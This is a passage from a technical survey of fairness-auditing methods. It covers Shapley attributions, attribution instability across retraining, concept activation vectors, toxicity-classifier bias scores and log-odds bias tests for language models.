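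The interventional rule is the better default for a cross-label gap because the usual question is whether the model itself uses the attribute differently across labels. A conditional gap also includes the effect of proxies.

### Impossible inputs

The interventional rule can combine one person's age with another person's work experience, producing a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example with two correlated features, where some of the evaluated points lie well outside the training data. The model has to extrapolate there, so its outputs may be arbitrary.

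Some combinations are impossible, not just rare. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give the example of a bonus rule with three yes/no inputs: male, female and goals achieved. Everyone is either male or female, and the rule pays a bonus to males who achieved their goals and to females who achieved theirs, so only the goals matter for real employees. But if a test changes "male" from no to yes and leaves "female" at no, it compares a man with someone who is neither. That imaginary person gets no bonus even if they achieved their goals, so the rule appears to discriminate.

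Shapley values have the same problem when a woman who achieved her goals is compared with a man who achieved his. Starting from the man, switching "male" off first removes the bonus, and then switching "female" on restores it. In the opposite order, the intermediate input is both male and female and keeps the bonus. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives −1/2 for "male" and +1/2 for "female". Either value alone looks like bias, but they sum to zero, so an auditor should add them or switch both columns together.

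Sometimes no valid comparison person exists. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and a woman who took it is refused a bonus. To test for discrimination, an auditor would change her sex and leave everything else the same, but no man could have taken that leave.

Cooper and Bousdira define fairness without using another person as a comparison point. An explanation of a decision is a minimal set of the person's feature values that guarantees the same decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard any explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. An explanation is fair if it contains no protected feature, and a decision is unfair if none of the remaining explanations is fair. Their stricter standard requires every remaining explanation to be fair.

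Suppose the employer pays the bonus only to men. Being female is enough to explain why the woman was refused it. Having taken the leave is also enough, since only women can take it, but it covers fewer people, so the definition excludes it. That leaves her sex as the only explanation, which makes the decision unfair. In another of their examples, ignoring the constraints makes an unfair decision look fair. Once impossible combinations are excluded, an adoption agency's rule depends only on whether the partners share a race. If those combinations are included, the rule appears to approve a couple because both partners are the same race as the child.

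If the employer refuses the bonus to anyone who took three months of leave, the decision counts as fair under this definition because the explanation is the leave, which is not a protected feature. Yet only women can lose the bonus this way. The definition also only classifies decisions as fair or unfair, so although it works with any number of labels, an auditor can't use it to compare how strongly sex affects each one.

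### Ordinary encoding choices

How a developer chooses to represent age and race before training affects the attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, a paper from the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability. They used the XGBoost software to build ensembles of decision trees on two sets of 2018 census survey data from Virginia. The models for the first set, which covers 46,144 people, predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The models for the second, which covers 25,524 people, predicted public health insurance coverage.

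In the income data, the researchers left age in years or grouped it into buckets, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and trained a new model for each version. They then ranked the features for each person by the absolute size of their SHAP values. With five or ten buckets, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. More buckets generally made age more important.

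For race, they compared four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) with versions that kept one category and merged the rest. The average SHAP value of race fell in every merged version. When the two categories were Asian and everyone else, the average fell considerably overall, but for the few people whose most important feature was still race, it was higher than with four categories.

These changes may reflect real differences in how the model uses the attribute, rather than measurement error. A model that receives only "under 50" or "50 and over" cannot distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old, so it may depend less on age. Since Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time, their results combine changes in the model with changes in the explanation. They also measured importance for a single yes/no prediction, so the size of the effect on a cross-label gap is unknown. An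 auditor comparing two lenders' gaps should still check that both encode the attribute the same way.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Attributions can change even if the data, the encoding and the method stay the same, because many training procedures involve randomness, such as which rows of data each decision tree is trained on. When two features are strongly correlated, the model from one training run may rely mostly on the first feature and the model from another run mostly on the second, with almost no difference in accuracy.

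Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits any ranking of features by importance. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

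No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can produce two models that order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose model f gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, and model f′ does the reverse. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If it is stable, it also ranks j above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must rank k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts k above j, the same argument gives a contradiction with f.

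To measure how often retraining reverses a ranking, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features, with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Because one unstable pair was enough, datasets with many features had more chances to qualify. Of the datasets with at least 20 features, 93% were unstable, compared with 35% of the rest. The datasets came mostly from a benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data that lenders use.

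Correlated features make a ranking unstable only when they also have similar importance. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much.

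The paper's theorem on fairness audits also assumes that two features are strongly correlated and about equally important. Suppose an auditor flags a model if a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode for race, ranks above an ordinary feature such as income. Under the theorem's conditions, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half, and two auditors who each train their own copy would disagree about half the time. The Lending Club result shows that correlated features can have a stable ranking, so the paper's abstract is too broad when it calls such audits "provably unreliable under collinearity".

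Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't solve the problem when the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging each feature's importance over them. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, so the ranking becomes more stable, but it is no longer complete because features with equal importance are tied.

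Averaging over models also takes more computation. In their simulated data, 25 models were enough to bring reversals below 1%. For the pair of tumour measurements, averages over 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. They report no reversals with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so this is weak evidence, and by their own formula about 120 are needed. In a fairness audit, the average also describes only what the training procedure tends to produce, while each applicant is assessed by one particular model, which may rely on a protected attribute more than the average does.

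### What carries over to the cross-label gap

The theorem concerns the order of two features. A cross-label gap involves one feature and two labels, so the theorem does not imply that the gap is unstable. Sex might push approval down and decline up in every retrained model. The coin-flip result also relies on two features being interchangeable in the data, and approval and decline usually are not interchangeable.

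The argument does apply if someone ranks labels by how strongly the protected attribute influences them. If referral has the largest attribution in one training run and decline has the largest in another, no complete ranking of the labels can be both faithful to each model and stable across the two runs.

When a protected attribute is highly correlated with another feature, two models can make nearly the same predictions but get different audit results. Suppose age A and work experience x₁ are standardized and have a correlation of 0.98. One training run produces a model whose log-odds of approval against decline are x₁, and another produces a model whose log-odds are 0.5x₁ + 0.5A. Their log-odds typically differ by only about 0.1. But for someone one standard deviation above the average age, the interventional gap for age is 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. With a tolerance of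 0.25, the first model would pass the audit and the second would fail.

A gap is easier to average than a ranking because it is a number and needs no tie-breaking. An auditor can report its average and spread over retrained models. Individual results need particular care. Caraker and colleagues argue that if rankings over a whole dataset are unstable, explanations for single people are on average at least as unstable. In a simulation with 25 models and five correlated types of income, 43% of rejected loan applicants had a main reason for rejection that depended on which model the lender used.

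### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution can be interpreted only relative to the assumptions behind it. For a cross-label gap, these include the attribution method, whether it explains logits or probabilities, the comparison point, the rule for absent features and the encoding of the protected attribute. The auditor should also state any constraints between features and how the calculation handled impossible inputs.

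Sampling error and variation from retraining should be reported separately, because a larger comparison sample reduces only the sampling error. Caraker and colleagues estimated one neural network's SHAP values 20 times, using a different random sample as the comparison point each time. With samples of 50, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and with samples of 200, 4% were. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.

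Suppose an auditor trains 25 models, and the gap for sex between approve and decline averages −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.34 to −0.26. Individual models vary much more, and most have gaps between −0.5 and −0.1. If the lender's own model has a gap of −0.45 and the tolerance is 0.4 in either direction, that model fails even though the average is well within the limit. The auditor should report the deployed model's gap, with a confidence interval for sampling error, alongside the average and spread from retraining.

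## Published diagnostics and what tests of them found

Few published diagnostics compute a cross-label gap directly. Some score each label separately, and an auditor can compare the scores. Others average over the labels or examine a single output. The best-known diagnostics date from 2017 to 2022, and their developers tried them on models that are now old. But researchers still use the calculations, and tested several again in 2025 and 2026.

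### Concept activation vectors

An auditor can compute the attribution of sex only if sex is one of the model's inputs, and an image classifier's inputs are pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) avoid this limitation by defining a concept such as "female" with a set of example images. They call their method testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

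Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. The analyst runs the concept images and a set of random images through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept images. For an image x, the sensitivity of label k to the concept is the rate at which the label's logit changes as the activations move in that direction:

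S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations and hₖ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit of label k. The TCAV score of a label is the share of its images for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

A score near 1 means the concept raises the label's logit for almost every image, while a score near 0.5 means its effect has no consistent direction.

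A random set of images would also produce a vector. To screen out meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim et al., 2018) applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s that had no labels for gender or race. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the label "apron". A concept for a racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which quantified a link that an earlier study had described. For these results, TCAV's linear classifier separated images of one concept from images of related concepts instead of random images, so the "apron" score measures the effect of "female" relative to those related concepts.

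Kim and colleagues also checked the method on networks whose behaviour they could test independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in images that carried a written caption, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on images without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The check did not involve a protected attribute, but it is good evidence that TCAV can detect which concept a network uses.

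The TCAV score is much less suited to comparing labels, because it counts how often a concept raises a label's logit and ignores by how much. If the "female" concept raises the "apron" logit by 0.01 for every apron image and the "nurse" logit by 2 for every nurse image, both labels score 1 and the gap between them is zero. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use a measure that includes the size of the effect.

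The scores of two labels also come from different images, so a difference between the scores may reflect the images rather than the labels. Because each score uses a single logit, an arbitrary shift of all the logits can change it. An auditor could avoid all these problems by using one fixed set of images to calculate the sensitivity of the difference between two logits, and reporting the average size of that sensitivity.

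### Identity terms and toxicity labels

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) used TCAV to compare labels on the same texts. They studied a publicly available classifier built on the language model RoBERTa that scores online comments for toxicity and for subtypes such as insult, threat and identity attack. A comment can have several of these labels at once. The classifier's developer had already trained it to reduce bias against harmless comments that mention identity groups.

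The concepts were sets of short sentences of the form "[group] are [adjective]", with 100 adjectives at each of five levels from very negative to very positive. For each concept, the researchers made 100 vectors, each the average of the activations for 50 randomly chosen sentences. They took 1,000 random tweets and calculated, for each label, the share of tweets for which the label's logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. As a control, they used sentences about "these things", which scored zero or almost zero on every label.

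The table gives the average scores for sentences with neutral adjectives, which should not make a comment look toxic.

| Group in the sentence | Toxicity | Identity attack | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Women | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Immigrants | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Muslims | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Gay people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
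| Black people | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison has to cover several labels, as the row for women shows. The score for identity attack is close to its maximum, but an auditor who looked only at insults would find no effect. Neutral sentences about gay people score 0.88 for sexually explicit content, while those about every other group score zero.

Even with very positive adjectives, sentences about Black people scored 0.92 for toxicity and 0.99 for identity attack. Nejadgholi and colleagues write that a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" would also make the insult label more likely, but their insult scores of 0.14 for positive adjectives and 0 for very positive ones give little support for this.

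The classifier responds weakly to abuse of disabled people, although their row of zeros looks like the fairest in the table. Sentences with negative adjectives about "these people" score 0.83 for toxicity and 0.92 for insult, but the same adjectives applied to disabled people score 0.01 and 0.13. Even very negative sentences about disabled people score 0 for identity attack, whereas those about each of the other six identity groups score 1.00. A tolerance on the differences between labels would not catch this, because the classifier is not sensitive enough on any of the three labels.

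The study also gives a reason for caution about counting signs, because the label with the higher TCAV score was not the one whose probability rose most. For sentences of the form "They are [negative adjective]", insult has a higher TCAV score than toxicity (0.77 against 0.47). But when the researchers added such sentences to tweets, the model's probability for toxicity rose more than its probability for insult (0.12 against 0.10). The two calculations differ in other ways too, since one uses tiny changes in activations and the other adds a whole sentence.

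In another test, Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive adjectives into one concept. Adding the concept's sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, yet the TCAV score was 0.01. They count this as an advantage, because it shows that the score responds only to concepts the model has learned as a coherent whole. For an auditor it is a risk, because the score can be close to zero even when the effect on the output is substantial.

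All the sentences follow one grammatical pattern, so the scores may differ for other ways of mentioning a group. The method also cannot measure how the classifier treats comments written by members of a group, because it tests only comments about the group.

### Unstable scores

TCAV scores vary between runs because the vector depends on which random examples the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured this variation for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. For tables, they used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and defined the concepts "male" and "female" from its sex column. For each number of random examples from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors and compared them.

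As expected, the variance of the vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. A sensitivity of +0.01 counts fully toward the score and one of −0.01 doesn't count at all, so a tiny change in the vector can change whether an input counts, however many examples the analyst uses. They recommend splitting the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which makes the variance of the average inversely proportional to the number of runs.

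Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, think it is better to change the score. They use all the examples to compute one vector and replace each yes/no vote with a gradual one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α × S(x))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant α sets how steep the rise is, and the score approaches the original one as α grows. With α = 1, sensitivities of +0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0. Assuming normal distributions, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which their score has the same mean as the average over several runs and no larger variance.

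The gradual vote fixes the instability near zero, but it barely distinguishes between strong effects. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 3 counts as 0.999 and one of 30 counts as 1, so a label that the concept affects ten times as strongly gets almost the same score. The plain average of the sensitivities would show the difference. It should also be steadier than the vote, because Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of each sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N. An auditor can compare these averages across labels when the model, layer and vector are the same.

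### Prediction sensitivity

No concept vector is necessary when the protected attribute is an input. In *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, Maughan and Near (2020) introduced prediction sensitivity, the absolute gradient of the prediction with respect to that input. They trained a small neural network on the Adult data and computed the measure for all 14 features of every person in the test set. The network was biased according to the usual group measures, predicting a high income for women at 53% of the rate for men.

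Gender had a considerable sensitivity, but "relationship" had the highest average sensitivity of any feature. It records a person's place in the household, with values such as husband and wife, so it largely indicates the sex of married people. Maughan and Near suggest that it may act as a proxy for gender. An audit of the gender column alone would have missed any influence gender had through "relationship".

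They also simulated an alarm that rejects any prediction whose sensitivity to gender exceeds a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the remaining predictions became more equal between men and women. This is weak support for the measure because it comes from one model and one dataset, and they did not measure the effect on accuracy.

Maughan and Near warn against comparing sensitivities across models, because the scale depends on the architecture and the trained weights. A sensitivity of 0.1 is small in a model where other features reach 10 but may be large in another model, so no single tolerance works for all models. Comparing labels within one model is safer, but with three or more labels, the absolute value does not show which labels gain and which lose.

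*Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* tested the measure on more data, including COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. There is no list of truly unfair individual predictions to check against, so the study trained one model normally and another with a technique that reduces dependence on the protected attribute, and called a prediction "unfair" if the two models gave different predictions. With the simpler of two architectures, the predictions differed for 1,015 of 6,188 people in Adult and 381 of 1,235 in COMPAS.

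The average sensitivity was higher for the "unfair" predictions on both datasets. But on COMPAS the distributions for "fair" and "unfair" predictions looked much alike, and the measure was only modestly accurate at sorting individual predictions into the two groups. Taking the highest sensitivity among slightly altered copies of each person's data changed little. It is unclear how much weight these results deserve, because some of the "unfair" labels are probably wrong. Two models can disagree about a borderline case for reasons unrelated to fairness.

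### Agreement with human judgement

Krishna and colleagues asked people which predictions were biased. Their weighted average of absolute gradients, which they call accumulated prediction sensitivity, has the formula:

P = wᵀJv

Here J holds the absolute gradients, with one row per label and one column per input. The vector v weights the inputs and w weights the labels, and the entries of each are non-negative and sum to one.

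The woman in the loan model had probability gradients with respect to sex of −0.28, +0.13 and +0.15. If v selects sex and w gives each label one third, her P is about 0.19. A model whose gradients had the opposite signs would favour women for approval but have the same P. An auditor who cares mainly about declines could put all the weight on that label, which gives P = 0.15. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggested giving more weight to more serious diseases in medicine, but did not test this.

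The experiments used two text classifiers. One assigned biographies to 28 occupations, and the other decided whether online comments were toxic. For each classifier, the researchers took 900 texts that it had misclassified and asked at least three people per text whether the prediction looked biased by gender. The instructions included an example of a biased prediction, in which a model labels a woman with 25 years in data analytics as a nurse. The annotators agreed moderately well, and the majority judged about half of the predictions biased.

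The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with these judgements. The word-swap baseline replaces gendered words with their counterparts, such as "she" with "he", and records how much the prediction changes. In the other rows, v gives weight either to words from a list of gendered terms or to words that a second model uses to predict the person's gender. The last row also multiplies these weights by the numbers that represent each word inside the classifier.

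| Measure | Biographies | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| P with equal weight on all words | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| P with a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| P with a gender model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| P with a gender model and word representations | 0.441 | 0.374 |

With the word list, P is hardly better than the word swap. Most of the improvement comes from the gender model, which can pick up words such as "volleyball" that a list of gendered terms would omit. The result therefore depends on the quality of the gender model. When Krishna and colleagues halved the number of women in its training data, the correlation on biographies fell from 0.441 to 0.259, below the word swap's.

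Even the best correlation, 0.441, is modest, since it means the human judgements account for about 19% of the variation in P. The figures also apply only to misclassified texts, which the researchers chose to find more biased predictions. A deployed model also makes many correct predictions, and the correlation for those could be quite different.

The paper proves that P is zero if a model satisfies statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. The theorem is easy to misread because the paper defines parity as a prediction that stays the same when only the protected inputs change. This definition rules out direct dependence on the protected attribute, but groups can still receive an output at different rates.

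In an example from the paper's appendix, a model decides whom to hire from years of education and hair length. Gender is in the data, but the model does not use it. Hair length averages 2 for men and 10 for women, so the model hires women more often even though P for gender is zero. Krishna and colleagues recommend multiplying the model's gradient for hair length by an estimate of how much hair length changes with gender, which was 7.98 in their simulated data. P is then above zero, but it measures an association in the data as well as the model's own use of gender.

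### Agreement with word swaps

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used the word swap as the standard for judging attribution methods, rather than as a baseline to beat. They tested 16 variants of these methods on hate-speech detection, with language models from BERT (2018) to Qwen3 (2025). For each text, they took the attribution with the largest absolute value among the words that identify a race, gender or religion. They then replaced those words with terms for other groups and measured the average change in the probability of the model's prediction. If the two numbers correlate strongly, the attribution can flag predictions that depend on the group.

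The best methods generally had high correlations across models and types of bias. They included occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in the output, and gradient methods that combine the many numbers representing a word into a single size without a sign. Versions of the gradient methods that averaged these numbers, which keeps the sign, did considerably worse. Wang and colleagues think this is because it is hard to determine in which direction a word pushes the prediction.

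A cross-label gap depends on the signs, so a method that finds biased predictions well may be a poor choice for deciding whether an identity term pushes one label up and another down. Occlusion looks the most promising because it did well with the sign included.

The attributions were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Preferring the model that relies less on identity words can mean choosing the one with the larger gap in errors between groups. One version of BERT was trained on the original texts plus copies with the identity words swapped. For race, this reduced the average effect of a word swap from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the difference between Black and white groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

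### SHAP values of race by outcome

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* uses the mean absolute SHAP value to check for demographic parity and adds a test for equalized odds. The test sorts people by their true outcome and, within each outcome, compares the distribution of race's SHAP values between groups. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

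The study applied these tests to the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its model was not available, so the study trained a substitute with XGBoost and explained that instead. As a baseline, it shuffled race at random among the defendants.

| Measure | Race | Shuffled race |
|---|---|---|
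| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Distance between races, Y = 0 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Distance between races, Y = 1 | 0.100 | 0.012 |

In the substitute model, being white raised the predicted chance of a favourable outcome and being Black lowered it. This is weak evidence about COMPAS itself, because a substitute that lacks some of the original's inputs can use race to make up for them even if the original does not use race.

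It is also unclear what Y stands for. In the description of the model, Y = 1 means a low risk score, but in the test for equal opportunity it means that the person did not reoffend. If Y is the risk score, the study sorted people by the tool's own output, and the distances do not measure equalized odds, which requires the true outcome.

Even with the right label, sorting may add little. In a linear model, the distance between races is the size of the weight on race, whatever the outcome, and if the groups are of equal size, the mean absolute value is half that. A single weight of about 0.1 would produce all three figures in the table. A model that does not use race would score zero on every test, though its error rates might still differ between races.

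Comparing the contributions of all the features makes more sense for a question about error rates, and Özbulak and colleagues do this in their study of medical images. They treat the amount of cancellation between contributions only as a diagnostic, because little cancellation is a good sign only if the differences in scores and in contributions are both small.

### Ranking labels by their association with gender

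A model with thousands of labels raises a different problem, because an auditor has to decide which ones to inspect first. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, studied this with Open Images, a dataset that has nearly 20,000 labels. For each label y, they calculated an association gap:

gap(y) = A(woman, y) − A(man, y)

A comparison of several measures of how often two labels appear on the same image found that the choice of measure changes which labels look most biased. Two of the measures shared only 7 of their top 100 labels.

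Much of the disagreement comes from how common the labels are. The difference in rates is the share of images labelled "woman" that also have label y, minus the same share for "man". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two labels appear together and how often they would by chance. The PMI gap between "woman" and "man" is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares above. A normalized version divides each PMI value by the absolute value of the logarithm of the two labels' joint probability, a divisor that is large for rare labels.

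Suppose half of the images have the label "woman" and the other half "man". A common label appears on 30% of the images of women and 20% of those of men. A rare label appears on 0.02% of the images of women and 0.002% of those of men.

| Measure | Gap for the common label | Gap for the rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates (percentage points) | 10 | 0.018 |
| PMI | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| Normalized PMI | 0.19 | 0.21 |

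The first measure scores the common label much higher, the second scores the rare label much higher, and the third scores them about equally. Aka and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The 100 labels with the largest differences in rates each appeared on at least 6,104 images, and those most skewed towards women included "Happiness" and "Fashion". The top 100 labels by PMI each appeared on between 15 and 10,551 images, and included "Treggings" and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle. Normalized PMI ranked both common and rare labels highly.

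PMI is also noisy for rare labels. If a label appears on 14 images of women and one of a man, one more image of a man halves the ratio. Aka and colleagues recommend normalized PMI because it can rank rare and common labels together, without a separate threshold for each frequency level. This is practical, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked labels are the most harmful. Aka and colleagues leave open whether the measure would also suit models with few labels, such as models for loan applications.

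An association gap also does not measure influence. "Woman" and "man" are labels on the images, not inputs, and "lipstick" may appear more often with "woman" because more of the women in the photographs wear it. To find out whether a person's apparent gender affects the lipstick label, an auditor would have to change the apparent gender in the image and keep the lipstick the same.

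## Language models that choose among answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. If the model is given a description of a loan applicant and told to answer "approve", "refer" or "decline", those three words are the output labels. The applicant's sex is no longer a separate input, so to measure its influence an auditor changes the words that convey it, such as a name, a pronoun or the phrase "a 40-year-old woman", and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.

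### The shift in log-odds

For two answers i and j, the auditor calculates

shift = log(pᵢ / pⱼ) for the woman's prompt − log(pᵢ / pⱼ) for the man's prompt

The cross-label gap in logits, with the man's prompt as the comparison point, is the change in the log odds between two answers when the prompt describes a woman instead of a man. Adding the same constant to all the logits for either prompt doesn't change the gap. Suppose the probabilities of approve, refer and decline are 60%, 25% and 15% for the woman and 70%, 20% and 10% for the man. Her odds of approval against decline are 4 to 1 and his are 7 to 1, so the gap is log 4 − log 7 = −0.56. Between approve and refer it is −0.38.

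An answer can correspond to several tokens, such as "Yes" with and without a space in front. *RBCorr* (2026), a paper on models' built-in preferences for particular answers, adds up the probabilities of these variants. A constant preference for "yes" doesn't affect the shift, because it raises the log-odds by the same amount for both prompts.

A protected attribute can shift a model's log-odds without changing its final answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Making the gendered words in a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

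A model may also react to the change in wording rather than to the attribute. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. They therefore recommend comparing each demographic edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens.

One study applied this test to Llama 3.1 70B with 70 yes/no decisions about a 60-year-old white man. Changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of 14 changes of race, gender or age altered the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. The test did not account for the direction of the changes, so it can miss a consistent bias. For example, a paraphrase might raise the log-odds in half of the scenarios and lower them in the other half, while "Black" raises them in nearly all. The two edits could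 then cause changes of the same average size, although only the change to "Black" consistently favours one group.

### Hidden probabilities and free text

Some services do not reveal probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) checked this method on one small model, OLMo-7B, by asking each survey question 100 times. The shares of the answers closely matched the model's probabilities. Sampling also suits models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the probability of an answer depends on that reasoning.

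Sampling is much less precise than reading off the probabilities. With 100 answers to each prompt and both options equally common, the shift has a standard error of about 0.28, so a shift of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.09. The auditor also has to keep the temperature constant. This setting controls how random the answers are. The model divides its logits by the temperature, so all log-odds are 1.43 times as large at 0.7 as at 1. At zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the counts can't be used to estimate the log-odds.

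Free text has no fixed list of answers, so the auditor has to score it first, for example by how positively it describes the person. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) scored nearly a million résumé summaries, varying only the candidates' names. The same résumé could receive a different evaluation under a different name, but no group was consistently worse off. A comparison of group averages would miss this instability. Sorting the texts into categories such as "recommend" and "reject" restores output labels, but the result then also depends on how accurate the sorting is.

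### UnQover

In many prompts, the model must choose which of two people fits a description, and it may tend to pick whoever is mentioned first. *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) introduces UnQover, a test that corrects for this. In one of its prompts, Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question is who was a hunter. The text gives no evidence for either answer, so a model that consistently favours Gerald may be relying on a stereotype.

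Suppose a model always gives the first-named person a score of 0.7 and the second 0.3. If the prompt names Gerald first, his score is 0.4 higher than Jennifer's, and an auditor might conclude that the model associates hunting with men. If the prompt names Jennifer first, her score is 0.4 higher. Each person's average score over both orders is 0.5, so the apparent bias disappears.

A model may also prefer a name regardless of the question. If Gerald scores 0.6 in both orders when the question is who was a hunter, and still scores 0.6 when it is who can never be a hunter, his lead has nothing to do with hunting. UnQover removes such preferences by subtracting the score for the negated question:

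B(x₁) = ½[S₁₂(x₁, a) + S₂₁(x₁, a)] − ½[S₁₂(x₁, ā) + S₂₁(x₁, ā)]

C(x₁, x₂) = ½[B(x₁) − B(x₂)]

S is the probability the model gives to person x₁ as the answer, and its subscripts show the order of the two names. The question is a, and its negation is ā. C lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the model favors x₁ over x₂.

The table shows the scores from a version of RoBERTa trained on a question-answering dataset called SQuAD.

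| Question | First-named person | Gerald's score | Jennifer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On the first row alone, the model seems to think of Jennifer as the hunter. The corrected scores are B = 0.165 for Gerald and −0.15 for Jennifer, so C is about 0.16 in Gerald's favour. (The paper prints 0.31, which omits the final ½.)

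Li and colleagues tested 15 models using 1.4 million examples on gender and occupation. The models trained on SQuAD all associated "nurse", "model" and "dancer" with female names. The models' errors were often larger than their biases. For example, in the largest RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, reversing the order of the names changed a person's score by 0.57 on average, while the strongest association between a gender and an occupation was 0.35.

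The negation step can also hide a real stereotype. If a model ignores the word "never", it gives both questions the same scores, so C is zero no matter how strongly the model associates hunting with men. An auditor should therefore first check that the model handles negation.

UnQover uses raw probabilities because ratios can exaggerate a difference between two unlikely answers. If a model gives one person a probability of 0.10 and the other 0.01, the log-odds are 2.3, even though the model would rarely name either person. Audits based on log-odds should also report the total probability of the listed answers.

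### Asking the model what mattered

Changing every factor in a prompt takes many queries, and it would be cheaper to ask the model which factors influenced its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, compared such self-reports with the effects of actual changes. The model answered a question and rated the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each factor three times, asked again, and recorded how often the answer changed. The score for a self-report is

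score = 1 − average of (reported importance − share of changed answers)²

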